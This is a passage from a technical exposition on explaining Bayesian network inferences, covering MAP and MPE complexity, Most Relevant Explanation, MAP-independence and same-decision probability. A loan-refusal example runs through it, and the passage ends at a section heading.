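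Computing the conditional probability of the MPE can be harder than finding the MPE. In the loan example, we found the largest entry without using the overall probability of refusal, but we needed that probability to calculate the figure of 0.219. If the threshold applies to P(u | e) instead of P(u, e), the question becomes PP-complete, like the conditional queries of the previous section.

MAP is harder still. Even checking one candidate requires summing over all the intermediate variables, which is itself a PP-complete problem. Park and Darwiche prove that MAP is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems that would be in NP if any PP question could be answered in a single step. The corresponding problem for Boolean formulas is to decide whether some setting of the first few variables makes the formula true for more than half the settings of the rest. MAP remains NP^PP-complete even when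 there is no evidence, every variable is binary, and every probability is as close to one half as we like. It is still NP-complete on polytrees, the loop-free networks on which belief propagation is exact.

Approximating the best explanation is also hard. If a formula can't be true, every state of its network has probability zero together with the evidence. A method that always came within a fixed ratio of the best probability would therefore find a state with non-zero probability exactly when the formula can be true. No fast method can guarantee such a ratio for all networks, for either MPE or MAP, unless P = NP.

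These results concern the worst case, and Kwisthout lists restrictions that make the problems tractable. Finding the MPE is feasible if the network has low treewidth, or if the MPE itself has a high probability. One algorithm decides whether any state has a probability above q in time proportional to the number of variables multiplied by

2^(log q / log(1 − q))

This factor is 2 when q is 0.5 but about 3.8 million when q is 0.1. For MAP, neither a high probability nor low treewidth is enough alone. The high probability must be combined with either low treewidth or few intermediate variables. MAP is also manageable when there are only a few targets and conditional queries are easy, since we can then try every combination of the targets' values (four for J and E).

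### What approximate methods find

When exact calculation takes too long, one shortcut is to compute the MPE and read off the values of the targets. For the adviser, this would give "disrupted income, no mix-up", which is not the MAP explanation. Park and Darwiche tested the shortcut on 59 random networks whose true answers they could compute. It was right for nine, and its worst answer was only 0.015 times as probable as the true one. In another test, it was right for 999 of 1,000 networks whose tables were almost entirely zeros and ones, but for only 100 of 1,000 when the table entries were random. So the shortcut seems reliable only when causes nearly determine their effects.

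Another shortcut is to choose the most probable value of each target separately. This was right for 31 of the same 59 networks, and it gives the adviser the correct answer, but it can combine values that are impossible together. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (Yuan, Lim and Lu, 2014) describes a circuit with four gates that let current through only when they are defective. Current can pass through gate A, or through gate B and then either C or D. Given that current is flowing, the probabilities that A, B, C and D are defective are 0.391, 0.649, 0.446 and 0.301. The shortcut therefore selects B as the only defective gate, but current can't reach the output through B alone.

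Local search begins with a guess and changes one variable at a time to raise the probability. When Park and Darwiche added it to the two shortcuts, they got the right answer for 43 of the 59 networks with the first and 42 with the second. But local search can get stuck, even in the loan network. Suppose the adviser looks for the MPE and starts with neither cause present, no missed payments and high overdraft use, a combination with probability 0.188. Changing only the income lowers the probability to 0.031, and changing only the missed payments lowers it to 0.047. No other single change raises it, so the search would have to change the income and the missed payments together to reach the MPE.

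In *Learning to Guide Local Search for MPE Inference in Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2026), Malhotra, Rahman and colleagues address this problem with a neural network trained on queries that a slower program has already solved. It predicts which changes bring the current state closer to a good solution, even if they lower the probability at first. If the chosen change brings the state closer with probability α > ½, the expected number of steps is at most the number of wrong values at the start divided by 2α − 1. With 20 wrong values and α = 0.6, that is at most 100 steps. The guided search consistently improved on two standard searches in networks with high treewidth. In *Learning to Condition* (2025), the same team trained a neural network to choose which variables a search should fix first, which greatly reduced the number of states to examine without making the answers worse.

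None of these searches shows how far its answer is from the best one. In *Probably Approximately Correct Maximum A Posteriori Inference*, Shorvon, Mallmann-Trenn and Watson (2026) draw joint states at random according to their probability given the evidence, and keep the most probable one. In the adviser's MAP problem, the search can stop as soon as it draws "neither cause", because all the other states together have a probability of only 0.459. But if the best state has a probability of one in a million, it takes about 4.6 million draws to be 99 percent sure of finding a state whose probability is within 1 percent of the best.

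They compared their samplers with five other approximate methods on twenty datasets. With a fifth of the variables as targets, their better sampler ranked first or joint first on 16 datasets without intermediate variables and on 19 with them. With half the variables as targets, ArgMaxProduct did best, ranking first or joint first on 18 datasets without intermediate variables and 14 with them, compared with 10 and 11 for the sampler. When the sampler started from ArgMaxProduct's answers, it found a more probable state in 40 percent of trials. An answer presented as the most probable may therefore be only the most probable one the program found, and explanations that rely on an approximate method should include this caveat.

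Approximation may not be worthwhile when there are few targets. Kwisthout's *Speeding up approximate MAP by applying domain knowledge about relevant variables* compares exact MAP with two approximate methods on four standard networks, using between four and eight targets. The more accurate approximate method, Annealed MAP, gave the wrong value to an average of 0.04 to 0.70 targets per query, depending on the network, and exact calculation was at least 11 times faster. The other method, which sums only over the variables that seem relevant, made more errors. Kwisthout calls the results inconclusive, partly because the software library handled MAP inefficiently, but they suggest that someone asking about a handful of possible causes should try an exact method first.

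### Whether the most probable state is an explanation

The most probable explanation may not explain the evidence, even when it is computed exactly. In *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, Chajewska and Halpern (2013) imagine a bag of 100 coins, 99 of which land heads nine times out of ten and one of which lands tails nine times out of ten. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it and gets tails. The coin is still probably one of the 99, but the toss has lowered that probability from 0.99 to 0.92. Chajewska and Halpern accept that the coin is biased towards heads as a possible diagnosis, but they think it wrong to call this an explanation, since a bias towards heads does not account for the tails.

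The adviser's MAP explanation has the same fault. "Neither cause" has a probability of 0.855 among all applicants but only 0.541 among refused ones, so the refusal is evidence against it. The probability of a disrupted income alone, by contrast, rises from 0.095 to 0.312. "Neither cause" is still the MAP explanation because most applicants have steady incomes and correct files.

Explanations can also include irrelevant variables. In the circuit, the MAP explanation over the four gates is that B and C are defective and A and D are not. This is at least possible, but the condition of A and D has no bearing on why current flows through B and C. Yuan and colleagues point out that MAP doesn't show which part of its answer matters. In a medical network with hundreds of diseases as targets, MAP would list every disease the patient doesn't have. The MPE is longer still, because it gives a value to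 every unobserved variable. Shimony calls this the overspecification problem, and it has led to methods that leave some targets out of the explanation.

The more details an answer contains, the less probable it is as a whole. If 20 unknowns are independent and the likelier value of each has a probability of 0.9, their most probable joint state has a probability of only 0.12. With 100 unknowns, it is about 1 in 38,000, and the 100 states that differ from it in a single value are together about 11 times as probable. If the likelier values are only slightly likelier than the alternatives, each of those states is nearly as probable as the most probable one. A MAP answer alone doesn't show how probable it is, how close the alternatives are, or whether learning one more fact would change it. For that reason, *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) describes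 the computation as a black box to its user.

One remedy is to report the k most probable states instead of one. Kwisthout gives the example of a doctor who wants to prescribe something that treats several plausible combinations of diseases, and adds that the second-best explanation helps to show how good the best one is. In the adviser's case, the MPE has probability 0.219, the next two states are tied at 0.188, and the fourth has probability 0.119. None of the last three includes a disrupted income or a mix-up, so a list of all four would show the adviser how weak the case for a disrupted income is. Finding the k-th best state is in general harder than finding the best one or answering a conditional query, but it is feasible if both k and the treewidth are small.

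### Splitting one option into a hundred

The most probable state depends on how finely the model divides its possibilities, a more basic problem that longer lists don't solve. Shimony (2013) shows in *Relevant Explanations* that this problem arises for variables with many values, even in a method that omits irrelevant variables. In his best-known example, a Mr Smith may go hiking on his holiday or stay at home.

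In Yuan and colleagues' version, Mr Smith is healthy with probability 0.8. He stays at home with probability 0.1 if he is healthy and 0.8 if he isn't. If he is healthy, he survives the holiday with probability 0.99 wherever he spends it. If he is unhealthy, he survives with probability 0.9 at home but only 0.1 on a hike. We learn that he is alive afterwards, and we want the most probable joint state of his health and his holiday. There are 100 similar hiking trails, which we can model as one option or as 100.

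| State, given that Mr Smith is alive | One hiking option | 100 separate trails |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, hiking | 0.758 | 0.0076 for each trail |
| Unhealthy, at home | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Healthy, at home | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Unhealthy, hiking | 0.004 | 0.00004 for each trail |

With one hiking option, the MAP explanation is that Mr Smith was healthy and went hiking. With 100 trails, it is that he was unhealthy and stayed at home, although the probability that he was healthy is 0.84 in both versions. Dividing the hiking option into five equally likely trails would be enough to change the explanation. If we learn instead that he died, the same division changes the MAP explanation from hiking while unhealthy to staying at home while unhealthy.

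A list of the ten most probable states would help little here. After the two states in which he stayed at home, it would contain eight interchangeable trails with a combined probability of about 0.06, so a reader would not learn that he had most probably gone hiking. Making health the only target works better. The MAP explanation is then "healthy" in both versions, because summing over the holiday adds the probabilities of the trails together. Dividing a target more finely can change the answer, even though dividing an intermediate variable does not.

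Divisions are rarely as artificial as a list of trails. Chajewska and Halpern point out that a model can treat hepatitis as one disease or split it into hepatitis A and hepatitis B, and that the split may make some other disease the best explanation. The loan network has the same weakness. If the adviser obtains the file and enters the missed payments and high overdraft use as evidence alongside the refusal, no intermediate variables remain unknown. The MPE and the MAP explanation then agree on a disrupted income without a mix-up, with a probability of 0.698, compared with 0.149 for neither cause.

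Suppose the network's builder had divided disrupted incomes into five equally likely kinds, such as redundancy, illness and reduced hours, all with the same effect on the file. The combination of any one kind with no mix-up would have a probability of 0.140, and the most probable explanation would become "neither cause", even though the probability of some disruption would still be 0.740. An applicant who receives a most probable explanation therefore needs to know which targets the analyst chose and what values each could take.

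## Explanations cut down to the factors that matter

A most probable explanation gives a value to every target, whether or not the target matters. Methods that shorten explanations by leaving out targets need either a test for irrelevant variables or a measure other than probability. Chajewska and Halpern point out that leaving out details almost always makes an account more probable, so the most probable partial explanation would be one of the shortest. For a refused applicant, it would be "the file is the applicant's own", with a probability of 0.853. This doesn't explain the refusal, since the refusal lowered that probability from 0.95.

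### Removing variables that make no difference

Shimony leaves a variable out only when its value makes no difference. He requires every assigned variable to be independent of its unassigned ancestors, given its assigned parents, and calls the result an independence-based assignment. The best explanation is the most probable such assignment that includes the evidence. In his example, an effect has four possible causes, and its probability is 0.9 if at least one cause is present and 0.1 if none is. An explanation that includes one cause as present can omit the other three, because they no longer affect the probability. If no cause is present, the explanation has to list all four as absent.

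Suppose we want to explain the missed payments in the loan example. If the file is mixed up, missed payments have a probability of 0.70 whatever the applicant's income, so "mix-up" is a complete explanation. "Disrupted income" also has to be combined with whether the file is mixed up, because the probability is 0.60 without a mix-up and 0.70 with one. If we want to explain the refusal instead, the test removes nothing and the method returns the full MPE.

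Shimony also proposes a looser test that ignores a variable if the lowest probability it can produce is at least 1 − δ times the highest. Under this test, "disrupted income" is a complete explanation of the missed payments once δ reaches about 0.143. But nothing in the network determines the right δ, and the exact probability of an explanation becomes hard to compute. Chajewska and Halpern add that even a shortened explanation must include a chain of variables from the evidence up to a variable without parents.

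Yuan and colleagues describe a method by de Campos, Gámez and Moral that shortens explanations after finding them. It takes the k most probable explanations and removes variables one at a time, as long as this doesn't reduce the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence given the explanation. The result can depend on k. With k = 1, the adviser from the previous section has only the most probable explanation of the refusal, "neither cause", and removing variables from it can't produce a cause. With k = 2, the method also considers "disrupted income, no mix-up" and shortens it to "disrupted income", which has a likelihood of 0.572. With k = 4, "both causes" has the highest likelihood, 0.638, although only 1.8 percent of refused applicants have both.

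### The generalized Bayes factor

Yuan and colleagues' own method, Most Relevant Explanation, searches all partial assignments of the targets for the one with the highest generalized Bayes factor. For an explanation x and evidence e, this is the likelihood ratio introduced earlier,

GBF(x; e) = P(e | x) / P(e | not x)

where "not x" covers every alternative to x. By Bayes' rule, P(e | x) equals P(x | e) · P(e) / P(x), and the same holds for "not x". When we divide one by the other, P(e) cancels:

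GBF(x; e) = [P(x | e) / P(not x | e)] / [P(x) / P(not x)]

The factor is therefore the odds of the explanation after the evidence divided by its odds before the evidence. The refusal raises the probability of a disrupted income from 0.10 to 0.331 and its odds from 0.111 to 0.494, so the factor is 4.45.

An explanation of the refusal can list each of the two causes as present, list it as absent or leave it out. It can't leave out both, so there are eight candidates. Disrupted income alone has the highest factor. Adding "no mix-up" lowers it to 4.33, and adding a mix-up lowers it to 3.74. A mix-up alone has a factor of about 3.3, and a mix-up with a steady income about 3.1. The other three candidates have factors below 1, so the refusal makes them less probable. The MAP explanation, "neither cause", has the lowest factor, 0.20.

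Irrelevant details lower the factor because they change what the explanation is compared with. Suppose we add the colour of the applicant's coat to "disrupted income". The likelihood stays the same, so likelihood alone doesn't distinguish the two explanations. But the alternatives now include applicants with a disrupted income and a different coat, whom the system refuses just as often, so P(e | not x) rises and the factor falls. Yuan and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the evidence has made the original explanation more probable.

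For details that do matter a little, they define a conditional Bayes factor, which measures how much a further detail y helps once x is in the explanation:

GBF(y; e | x) = P(e | x, y) / P(e | x, not y)

Adding y to an explanation x raises the score only if the conditional factor of y, P(e | x, y) / P(e | x, not y), is greater than P(not x) / P(not x | e). For applicants with a disrupted income, the probability of refusal is 0.638 with a mix-up and 0.569 without, so the conditional factor of a mix-up is 1.12. This is below the threshold of about 1.34, so the method leaves the mix-up out.

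The method captures explaining away in the same way. A mix-up has a factor of about 3.3 when we don't know the applicant's income, 4.5 when we know it is steady and 1.12 when we know it is disrupted.

### The circuit and other test cases

Yuan and colleagues compare the methods on the circuit from the previous section, where current flows only if A is defective, or if B and either C or D are defective. The prior probabilities of a defect are 0.016 for A, 0.10 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.10 for D, and the connections between gates occasionally fail. Given that current is flowing, the methods produce different explanations.

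| Method | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| Most probable single fault | B is defective |
| MAP | B and C are defective; A and D are not |
| Likelihood alone | All four gates are defective |
| Simplified k-best list | B and D are defective |
| Most Relevant Explanation | B and C are defective |

Ranking by likelihood puts four defects first because current is then almost certain to flow, however improbable four defects are. It also puts B and D (0.982) ahead of B and C (0.968), although C is more often defective than D. The generalized Bayes factor is 42.6 for B and C, 39.4 for A, and 35.9 for B and D. Raising the prior probability that A is defective from 0.016 to about 0.018 would be enough to bring A level with B and C.

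The four highest-scoring explanations in the circuit all include defects in B and C, so a list of the top few would be repetitive. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *Most Relevant Explanation*, therefore drop an explanation if a shorter version of it scores at least as high or a longer version scores higher. This leaves the three natural explanations of the current. In the loan example, however, a strict reading of the rule leaves only "disrupted income". It drops the file mix-up because "both causes" scores higher, even though it drops "both causes" too. Their program compares each candidate only with those it has kept, so it keeps the mix-up if it checks disrupted income first. An applicant would want the mix-up on the list, because they can have a mixed-up file corrected.

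In a small medical network, Most Relevant Explanation ranks bronchitis as the best explanation for shortness of breath, with a factor of 6.14, ahead of lung cancer (1.97) and tuberculosis (1.83). For an abnormal X-ray, lung cancer has a factor of 16.42, tuberculosis 9.69 and bronchitis 1.25. MAP's explanation for the X-ray is lung cancer together with bronchitis, although bronchitis doesn't affect X-rays in this network. In another network, where a student has failed a course, the best explanation is a bad theory mark (3.02), followed by bad practical work without extra work (2.30). MAP's answer gives values to all four target variables and has a factor below 0.1.

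One of the comparisons looks unreliable. Yuan and colleagues report that the simplification method explained the abnormal X-ray by the absence of lung cancer. But the likelihood they print beside this answer, 0.98, is the network's figure for patients who have lung cancer. The sign marking absence is probably a misprint, and if so, the simplified answer was sensible.

These case studies rely on the reader's sense of a good explanation. Yuan, Liu and colleagues ran a more objective test on five diagnostic networks, using cases drawn from the networks so they knew which faults were present. They measured precision, the share of reported faults that were real, and recall, the share of real faults that the method reported. In four of the networks, Most Relevant Explanation beat MAP and separate probabilities on at least one measure. Its explanations included on average 4.3 of 12 targets in one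 network and 4 of 9 in another. It did worse on the fifth network, where every target was faulty in every test case, so any omission was a mistake.

The method's advantage grew when each method could give three answers, but the test counted only the most precise of the three, which favours a method that gives varied answers. The test cases also came from the networks, so the results don't show how the method performs when a network is wrong.

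### High factors for improbable causes

An explanation can have a high factor and still be improbable. "Disrupted income" is the most relevant explanation of the refusal, but it is true of only 33 percent of refused applicants. "Both causes" has a higher factor than a mix-up alone, although a mix-up is about eight times as probable. In Chajewska and Halpern's bag of coins, only one coin is biased towards tails. After the toss lands tails, the explanation that this coin was drawn has a factor of 9 but a probability of only 0.083.

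Chajewska and Halpern propose judging each explanation by its prior probability and by the ratio by which it raises the probability of the evidence. They rank one explanation above another only if it is at least as good on both, and otherwise leave the choice to the user. Yuan and colleagues reply that the generalized Bayes factor combines both and gives a complete ranking. If the evidence multiplies the probabilities of two explanations by the same ratio above 1, the one with the higher prior has the higher factor. They are right, but the factor alone doesn't show how probable the top-ranked explanation is. An applicant should be given that probability too, for example: "a disrupted income is the best-supported cause, but it is probably not what happened to you".

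The factor is also only partly robust to finer divisions of a variable. In the example of Mr Smith's holiday, the most relevant explanation of his survival is that he was healthy, whether the model has one hiking option or 100 trails. But the most relevant explanation of his death changes from "unhealthy, hiking" with one option to "unhealthy" with 100. Unlike MAP, the method leaves out the trail as a detail.

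The result is worse in the loan example. Suppose we again divide disrupted incomes into five equally likely kinds with the same effects. Redundancy alone then has a factor of 3.47, but redundancy with a mix-up has 3.70 and becomes the best explanation, tied with the other four kinds when each is combined with a mix-up. Each of these five explanations fits only about 0.4 percent of refused applicants. Redundancy is so rare that ruling it out hardly changes the probability of refusal, so the threshold for adding a detail falls from 1.34 to 1.05. The mix-up's conditional factor is still 1.12, which is now above the threshold.

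A method could avoid this by treating the five kinds as one again, so that "any kind of disruption" would have its old factor of 4.45. Shimony allows an explanation to give a set of values, such as "redundancy or illness", instead of a single value, though he concedes his explanations remain unstable. Yuan and colleagues reject such sets of alternatives because n causes have about 2ⁿ of them, with no clear way to choose between them. That objection seems weaker when the values are kinds of one thing and the modeller can name the groups in advance.

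In *Most Inforbable Explanations*, Kwisthout treats the level of detail as a trade-off between probability and informativeness. "The patient is ill" may have a probability of 0.95 and "the patient has pneumonia" only 0.8, but the second is more useful to a doctor choosing a drug. He considers an explanation more informative the fewer complete states it allows, and looks for a short description that covers few states and has a high total probability.

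In one of Kwisthout's examples, a patient has chronic bronchitis alone with probability 0.48, emphysema alone with 0.37 and both with 0.10. MAP would report chronic bronchitis alone. Kwisthout prefers "COPD", the name for this group of diseases, which covers all three states with a total probability of 0.95. This is a good answer to false precision, but it doesn't measure relevance. For the refused applicant, the most probable description that covers two states is "no mix-up", which brings back the problem from the start of this section.

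### The cost of searching every subset

Most Relevant Explanation has more candidates than MAP because it can leave targets out of the explanation. For n targets with d values each, there are (d + 1)ⁿ − 1 partial assignments (Zhu and Yuan, 2016, *Exact Algorithms for MRE Inference*). Twenty yes-or-no targets have about a million complete assignments but 3.5 billion partial ones. Checking every partial assignment is practical for at most 15 targets. Researchers conjecture that the problem is NP^PP-hard, which would make it at least as hard as MAP.

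Building the explanation one variable at a time is faster but can miss the best combination. In the circuit, two methods that build explanations as trees both chose A and missed the combination of B and C, because B explains little without C or D.

Zhu and Yuan's exact algorithms avoid much of the search by calculating an upper limit on the factor for groups of candidates. They divide the evidence into parts that each depend on only a few targets, and find the most that each part could raise the probability of an explanation. Multiplying these figures gives the limit, and if it is below the best factor found so far, the algorithm can skip the group. These algorithms solved networks that exhaustive search could not. For larger problems, Zhu and Yuan's *Hierarchical Beam Search for Solving Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* describes a search that keeps only a limited number of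 promising candidates, and limits how many can come from the same parent so that they don't all resemble one another.

*Most Frugal Explanations in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2014) instead saves computation on the intermediate variables. The method sums only over those that seem relevant, tries sample values for the rest, and returns the explanation that is most often best. If the adviser treats both facts on the file as irrelevant, "neither cause" is best for three of the four possible files, so a vote over all four gives the same answer as MAP. A frugal explanation takes less computation to find but is no shorter, since it still includes a value for every target.

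### What the user still decides

A measure of relevance can select only variables that the user has made targets. The adviser considered only the two latent causes. If the missed payments and the overdraft use are targets too, the most relevant explanation of the refusal becomes "missed payments", with a factor of 8.97. This is a better reason for the decision, because the system had the missed payments on file. But the method leaves out high overdraft use, which the system also uses, because adding it would lower the factor to 7.55. The most relevant explanation can therefore omit factors behind a decision, so a lender with a duty to give its actual reasons shouldn't treat it as a complete list.

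The explanation also depends on the choice of evidence. In *Explainable Bayesian Networks applied to transport vulnerability*, de Waal and Joubert used the method on a network built from the records of 7,345 working-age people in a 2013 Cape Town travel survey. They asked what would explain the daily travel time of a fictitious young woman with a job. For more than six hours, the best explanation was that she went to work and took public transport on her first and third trips, with a factor of 152. For one and a half to six hours and for less than one and a half hours, the best explanation was only that she went to work, with factors of 11.15 and 6.74 respectively.

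Going to work can hardly explain why a journey is long if it explains a short journey equally well. This result probably arose because the evidence included her job as well as her travel time, and the score for going to work reflects how well it fits both. De Waal and Joubert connect the frequent appearance of work with her being employed. The rule for combining weights of evidence separates the two contributions, except that factors are multiplied where weights are added. The factor for her travel time, given her job, measures how well going to work explains the length of her journey.

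The same rule shows that one score in the loan example is misleading. When the evidence is the missed payments, the high overdraft use and the refusal, a disrupted income has a factor of 25.7. That counts as "strong" on the scale that Yuan and colleagues borrow from Harold Jeffreys. But the refusal's factor, given the file, is exactly 1, so the score comes entirely from the file and does not explain the decision.

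A high factor also doesn't show that one thing caused another. High overdraft use has a factor of 2.2 as an explanation of missed payments, although neither causes the other. Chajewska and Halpern would exclude it, because they accept only explanations that come before the evidence in a causal graph. Yuan and colleagues want a method that also works where nobody knows the causes, and they note that some good answers to "why" aren't causal. For example, wet grass can be someone's reason for believing it rained. Such explanations can help an analyst justify a belief about an applicant, but they don't help an applicant who wants to know what to change, since reducing the overdraft would not remove the missed payments.

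## What would change the answer: missing facts, recorded facts and uncertain probabilities

When the adviser in the loan example knew only that the system had refused the application, the MAP explanation was "neither cause", with a probability of 0.541. If the applicant then obtains part of the file and it shows missed payments, the MAP explanation becomes a disrupted income without a mix-up, at 0.477, and "neither cause" drops to 0.284. If the file shows no missed payments, "neither cause" rises to 0.900. The adviser's answer therefore depended on a fact that somebody could have looked up, but the answer alone didn't show this. A network's answer can also depend on particular recorded facts and on estimated probabilities.

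### Missing facts that could change the explanation

Kwisthout introduced a test for missing facts in *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence*. Let t* be the MAP explanation of the evidence e, and let X be a variable that nobody has observed. The explanation is MAP-independent of X if, for every value x that X could take,

argmaxₜ P(t, x, e) = t*

In other words, no observation of X would change the explanation. If some value would change it, the explanation is MAP-dependent on X.

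Kwisthout's example has a target A, some evidence C and an unobserved variable B, which has a probability of 0.6 of being in its default condition and is otherwise faulty. Given the evidence, A has a probability of 0.6 if B is in its default condition and 0.3 if B is faulty. While B is unobserved, the probability of A is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48, so the best explanation is "not A". If someone then checks B and finds nothing wrong, the probability of A rises to 0.6 and the best explanation changes to "A". Leaving B unobserved can therefore give a different explanation from assuming that B is in its default condition, even when the default is more likely than a fault.

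Kwisthout argues that counting a missing fact as relevant whenever it is not independent of the targets given the evidence would include too many facts. The loan example supports him. If the only target is whether the applicant's income was disrupted, the best answer after a refusal is that it was not. The probability of a disrupted income is 0.366 if the file is the applicant's own and 0.126 if it is mixed up. Both figures are below one half, so learning whether the file was mixed up would change the probability but not the answer.

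Missing facts can also matter only in combination. In another of Kwisthout's examples, the probability of A is 0.42 or 0.26 depending on one unobserved fact, and 0.44 or 0.30 depending on another. Neither fact alone can raise it above one half, but it is 0.60 if both are present. He calls an explanation weakly MAP-independent of a set of variables if no single one of them could change it, and strongly MAP-independent if no combination could. For twenty yes-or-no variables, the weak test needs at most 40 MAP computations and the strong test about a million.

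Kwisthout proves that the strong test is complete for the class co-NP^PP. A single combination of values that changes the explanation proves that the answer is "no", but checking even one combination can require a hard sum over the remaining variables. The proof is for a version of the problem that compares every case with one fixed threshold, and this version does not always match the original question. For one or a few missing facts, the test is feasible whenever computing the MAP explanation is. That may be enough in practice, since a reviewer usually has a particular document or test in mind.

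### Searching for the facts that matter

In *Efficient search for relevance explanations using MAP-independence in Bayesian networks* (2023), Valero-Leal, Bielza and colleagues look for every set of missing facts that could change an explanation. If a set is relevant in this sense, so is any larger set that contains it. But two irrelevant sets can become relevant when combined, so it is not enough to classify each variable separately. The paper therefore reports the smallest relevant sets and the largest irrelevant ones, which together determine the status of every other set.

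For a single missing fact, they use a comparison that resembles the weight of evidence. A value x makes a rival explanation t overtake t* if

P(x | t, e) / P(x | t*, e) > P(t* | e) / P(t | e)

The right-hand side is the ratio of the current explanation's probability to its rival's, and the left-hand side is how strongly the new fact favours the rival. After the refusal, "neither cause" is 1.73 times as probable as a disrupted income alone. Missed payments favour the disrupted income by a factor of 2.91, so it becomes the more probable of the two. "Neither cause" is 4.22 times as probable as a mix-up alone, and missed payments favour the mix-up by a factor of only 3.11, so the mix-up remains less probable.

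This comparison needs one pass through the network for each rival explanation, however many facts are missing. On Andes, a tutoring network of 223 variables, testing 200 missing facts against a single target took 0.34 seconds on average, while trying every value of every fact took 3.20 seconds. With ten targets there are far more rival explanations, and the comparison took 87 seconds, while trying every value took 5.

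Testing combinations takes longer. On a car insurance network with eight missing facts, checking every set took 40 seconds on average. Skipping sets whose status was already settled cut this to 9 seconds. With ten missing facts, the shortened search took 73 seconds, while a search that added one fact at a time took 6 or 7 seconds, depending on how it ordered them. The faster ordering found a largest possible irrelevant set in every run. Run times varied widely. Ten missing facts is also few, so the strong test is still impractical for large files.

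They also learned a network from hepatitis records and applied it to two invented patients whose physical signs were known but whose blood tests were missing. The network classed one patient as at high risk of dying, and no combination of test results could change that. It classed the other as low risk, but bilirubin and a clotting test together could change that classification, while the other tests could not. When they treated the state of the liver and the use of steroids as unknown, they could no longer rule out those other tests.

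The first result shows that the network would give the same answer after any further test. Valero-Leal and colleagues take this as confirmation that the high-risk patient is not a false positive, which goes too far, because if the network is wrong about patients like this one, it would still be wrong after more tests.

Some relevant facts are also of little use. For an older driver with a sports car and a bad record, the insurance network's best answer was that there had been no accident. Any one of six facts could change this answer, including medical costs, property costs and damage to the driver's own car. Most of these are consequences of an accident, so they would reveal one that had already happened but would not help an insurer set a premium beforehand.

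A yes-or-no test also ignores how likely a missing fact is to change the explanation. The student thesis *Comparing quantified MAP-dependence to other measures of relevance in Bayesian networks* makes this objection and tries a graded measure on the ALARM network for intensive care. Valero-Leal and colleagues propose adding the probabilities of all values that would change the explanation. For the adviser's explanation, the sum is 0.583 for missed payments and 0.537 for overdraft use, since high overdraft use would also make a disrupted income the best explanation.

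The figure for learning both facts, however, is only 0.314. Disrupted income replaces "neither cause" as the explanation only when the file shows both missed payments and high overdraft use. Someone who sees just one of these has to allow for the other, which often turns out to be absent. An adviser who knows only one of the two facts is therefore more likely to abandon the original explanation than one who knows both.

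### Whether to act before knowing more

Often the question is not which explanation is best but whether to do something. Suppose a reviewer checks a file for a mix-up whenever the probability of one exceeds 0.20. Given the refusal alone, the probability is 0.147, so the reviewer does nothing. The same-decision probability, which Adnan Darwiche and Arthur Choi proposed in 2010, is the probability that this choice would remain the same if the missing facts X were known:

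SDP = Σₓ P(x | e) · [the decision given x and e is the same as the decision given e]

The bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. For a yes-or-no target and a threshold of one half, the result is 1 exactly when the decision is MAP-independent of X.

If the reviewer checks the file for missed payments, the probability of a mix-up becomes 0.239 if there are any and 0.018 if there are none. The first figure is above the threshold, so the reviewer would still choose to do nothing only if the file shows no missed payments. The probability of that is 0.417 among refused applicants, so a reviewer who looks only at the refusal will more likely than not choose differently than they would after reading that one line of the file.

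Chen, Choi and Darwiche, in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, use this probability to decide when to stop gathering information and what to look up next if it is too early to stop. The loan example shows why these questions need care. The table gives the outcome for each possible file of a refused applicant.

| What the file shows | Share of refused applicants | Probability of a mix-up | Check the file? |
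|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and high overdraft | 0.314 | 0.153 | No |
| Missed payments only | 0.269 | 0.338 | Yes |
| High overdraft only | 0.223 | 0.019 | No |
| Neither | 0.194 | 0.017 | No |

With the whole file, the reviewer would check only the applicants who have missed payments without high overdraft use. The same-decision probability for both facts is therefore 0.731, compared with 0.417 for missed payments alone. A reviewer who looked up only the missed payments would check 58 percent of refused applicants. Reading the overdraft record as well would make more than half of those checks unnecessary.

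The result also depends on the threshold, and a threshold picked because it is a round number can make a choice look much firmer than it is. Renooij (2018), in *Same-Decision Probability*, studies how far the threshold can move before the same-decision probability changes, and applies the results to explaining classifiers. If the reviewer's threshold were 0.15 instead of 0.20, the present choice would still be to do nothing, since 0.147 is below both. But applicants with both facts on file have a mix-up probability of 0.153, so they would need a check, and the same-decision probability for the whole file would fall from 0.731 to 0.417.

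Computing the measure is harder than answering a conditional query. *An Exact Algorithm for Computing the Same-Decision Probability*, by Chen, Choi and Darwiche, states that the problem is PP^PP-complete. The program has to add up the probabilities of a possibly huge number of cases, and deciding which cases to count is itself a PP problem. The measure also ignores the harm a mistake would do and the effort a check would take. If a missed mix-up would do serious harm and the check takes a minute, a reviewer may reasonably check a file even when the decision is unlikely to change.

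### Recorded facts that fix the decision

Once the reviewer has the whole file, nothing else in the loan network can change the probability of refusal. The reviewer can still ask which recorded facts the decision depended on. When a Bayesian network itself makes the decision, a program can answer this exactly by translating the network into a logical formula and deriving the reasons from it.

Chan and Darwiche showed how to do this for simple networks in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2003). Their method produces a decision diagram, a kind of flow chart in which one follows the branch for each feature's value until reaching "yes" or "no". Shih, Choi and Darwiche extend the method to tree-shaped networks with hidden variables in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018). Their algorithm adds one feature at a time and merges the branches of two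 partly completed files if both would lead to the same decisions however the rest were filled in. This keeps the diagram from growing as fast as the number of possible files. The paper also proves that compiling even the simplest kind of network classifier is NP-hard, so merging cannot always help enough.

Their main example is a university that admits an applicant if the probability that they are suitable is at least 0.50. It considers work experience, whether this is a first application, the entrance exam and the grade average. Someone who fails the exam and has poor grades is rejected whatever the other two features are, so these two failures are a sufficient reason for the rejection. Someone who does well on all four counts has three sufficient reasons for admission:

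- work experience and good grades
- work experience, a first application and a pass in the exam
- a first application, a pass in the exam and good grades

Each set guarantees admission, but would no longer do so if any member were removed. The explanation is therefore not unique, and if a university gave only the shortest one, it would be true but would omit the exam.

The lists get longer when the files contain more facts. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes, and it was right 91 percent of the time. Its classification of one Republican had 30 sufficient reasons, the shortest of which contained nine votes. The list explains the classification correctly, but few people would want to read it.

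### What it would take to change the decision

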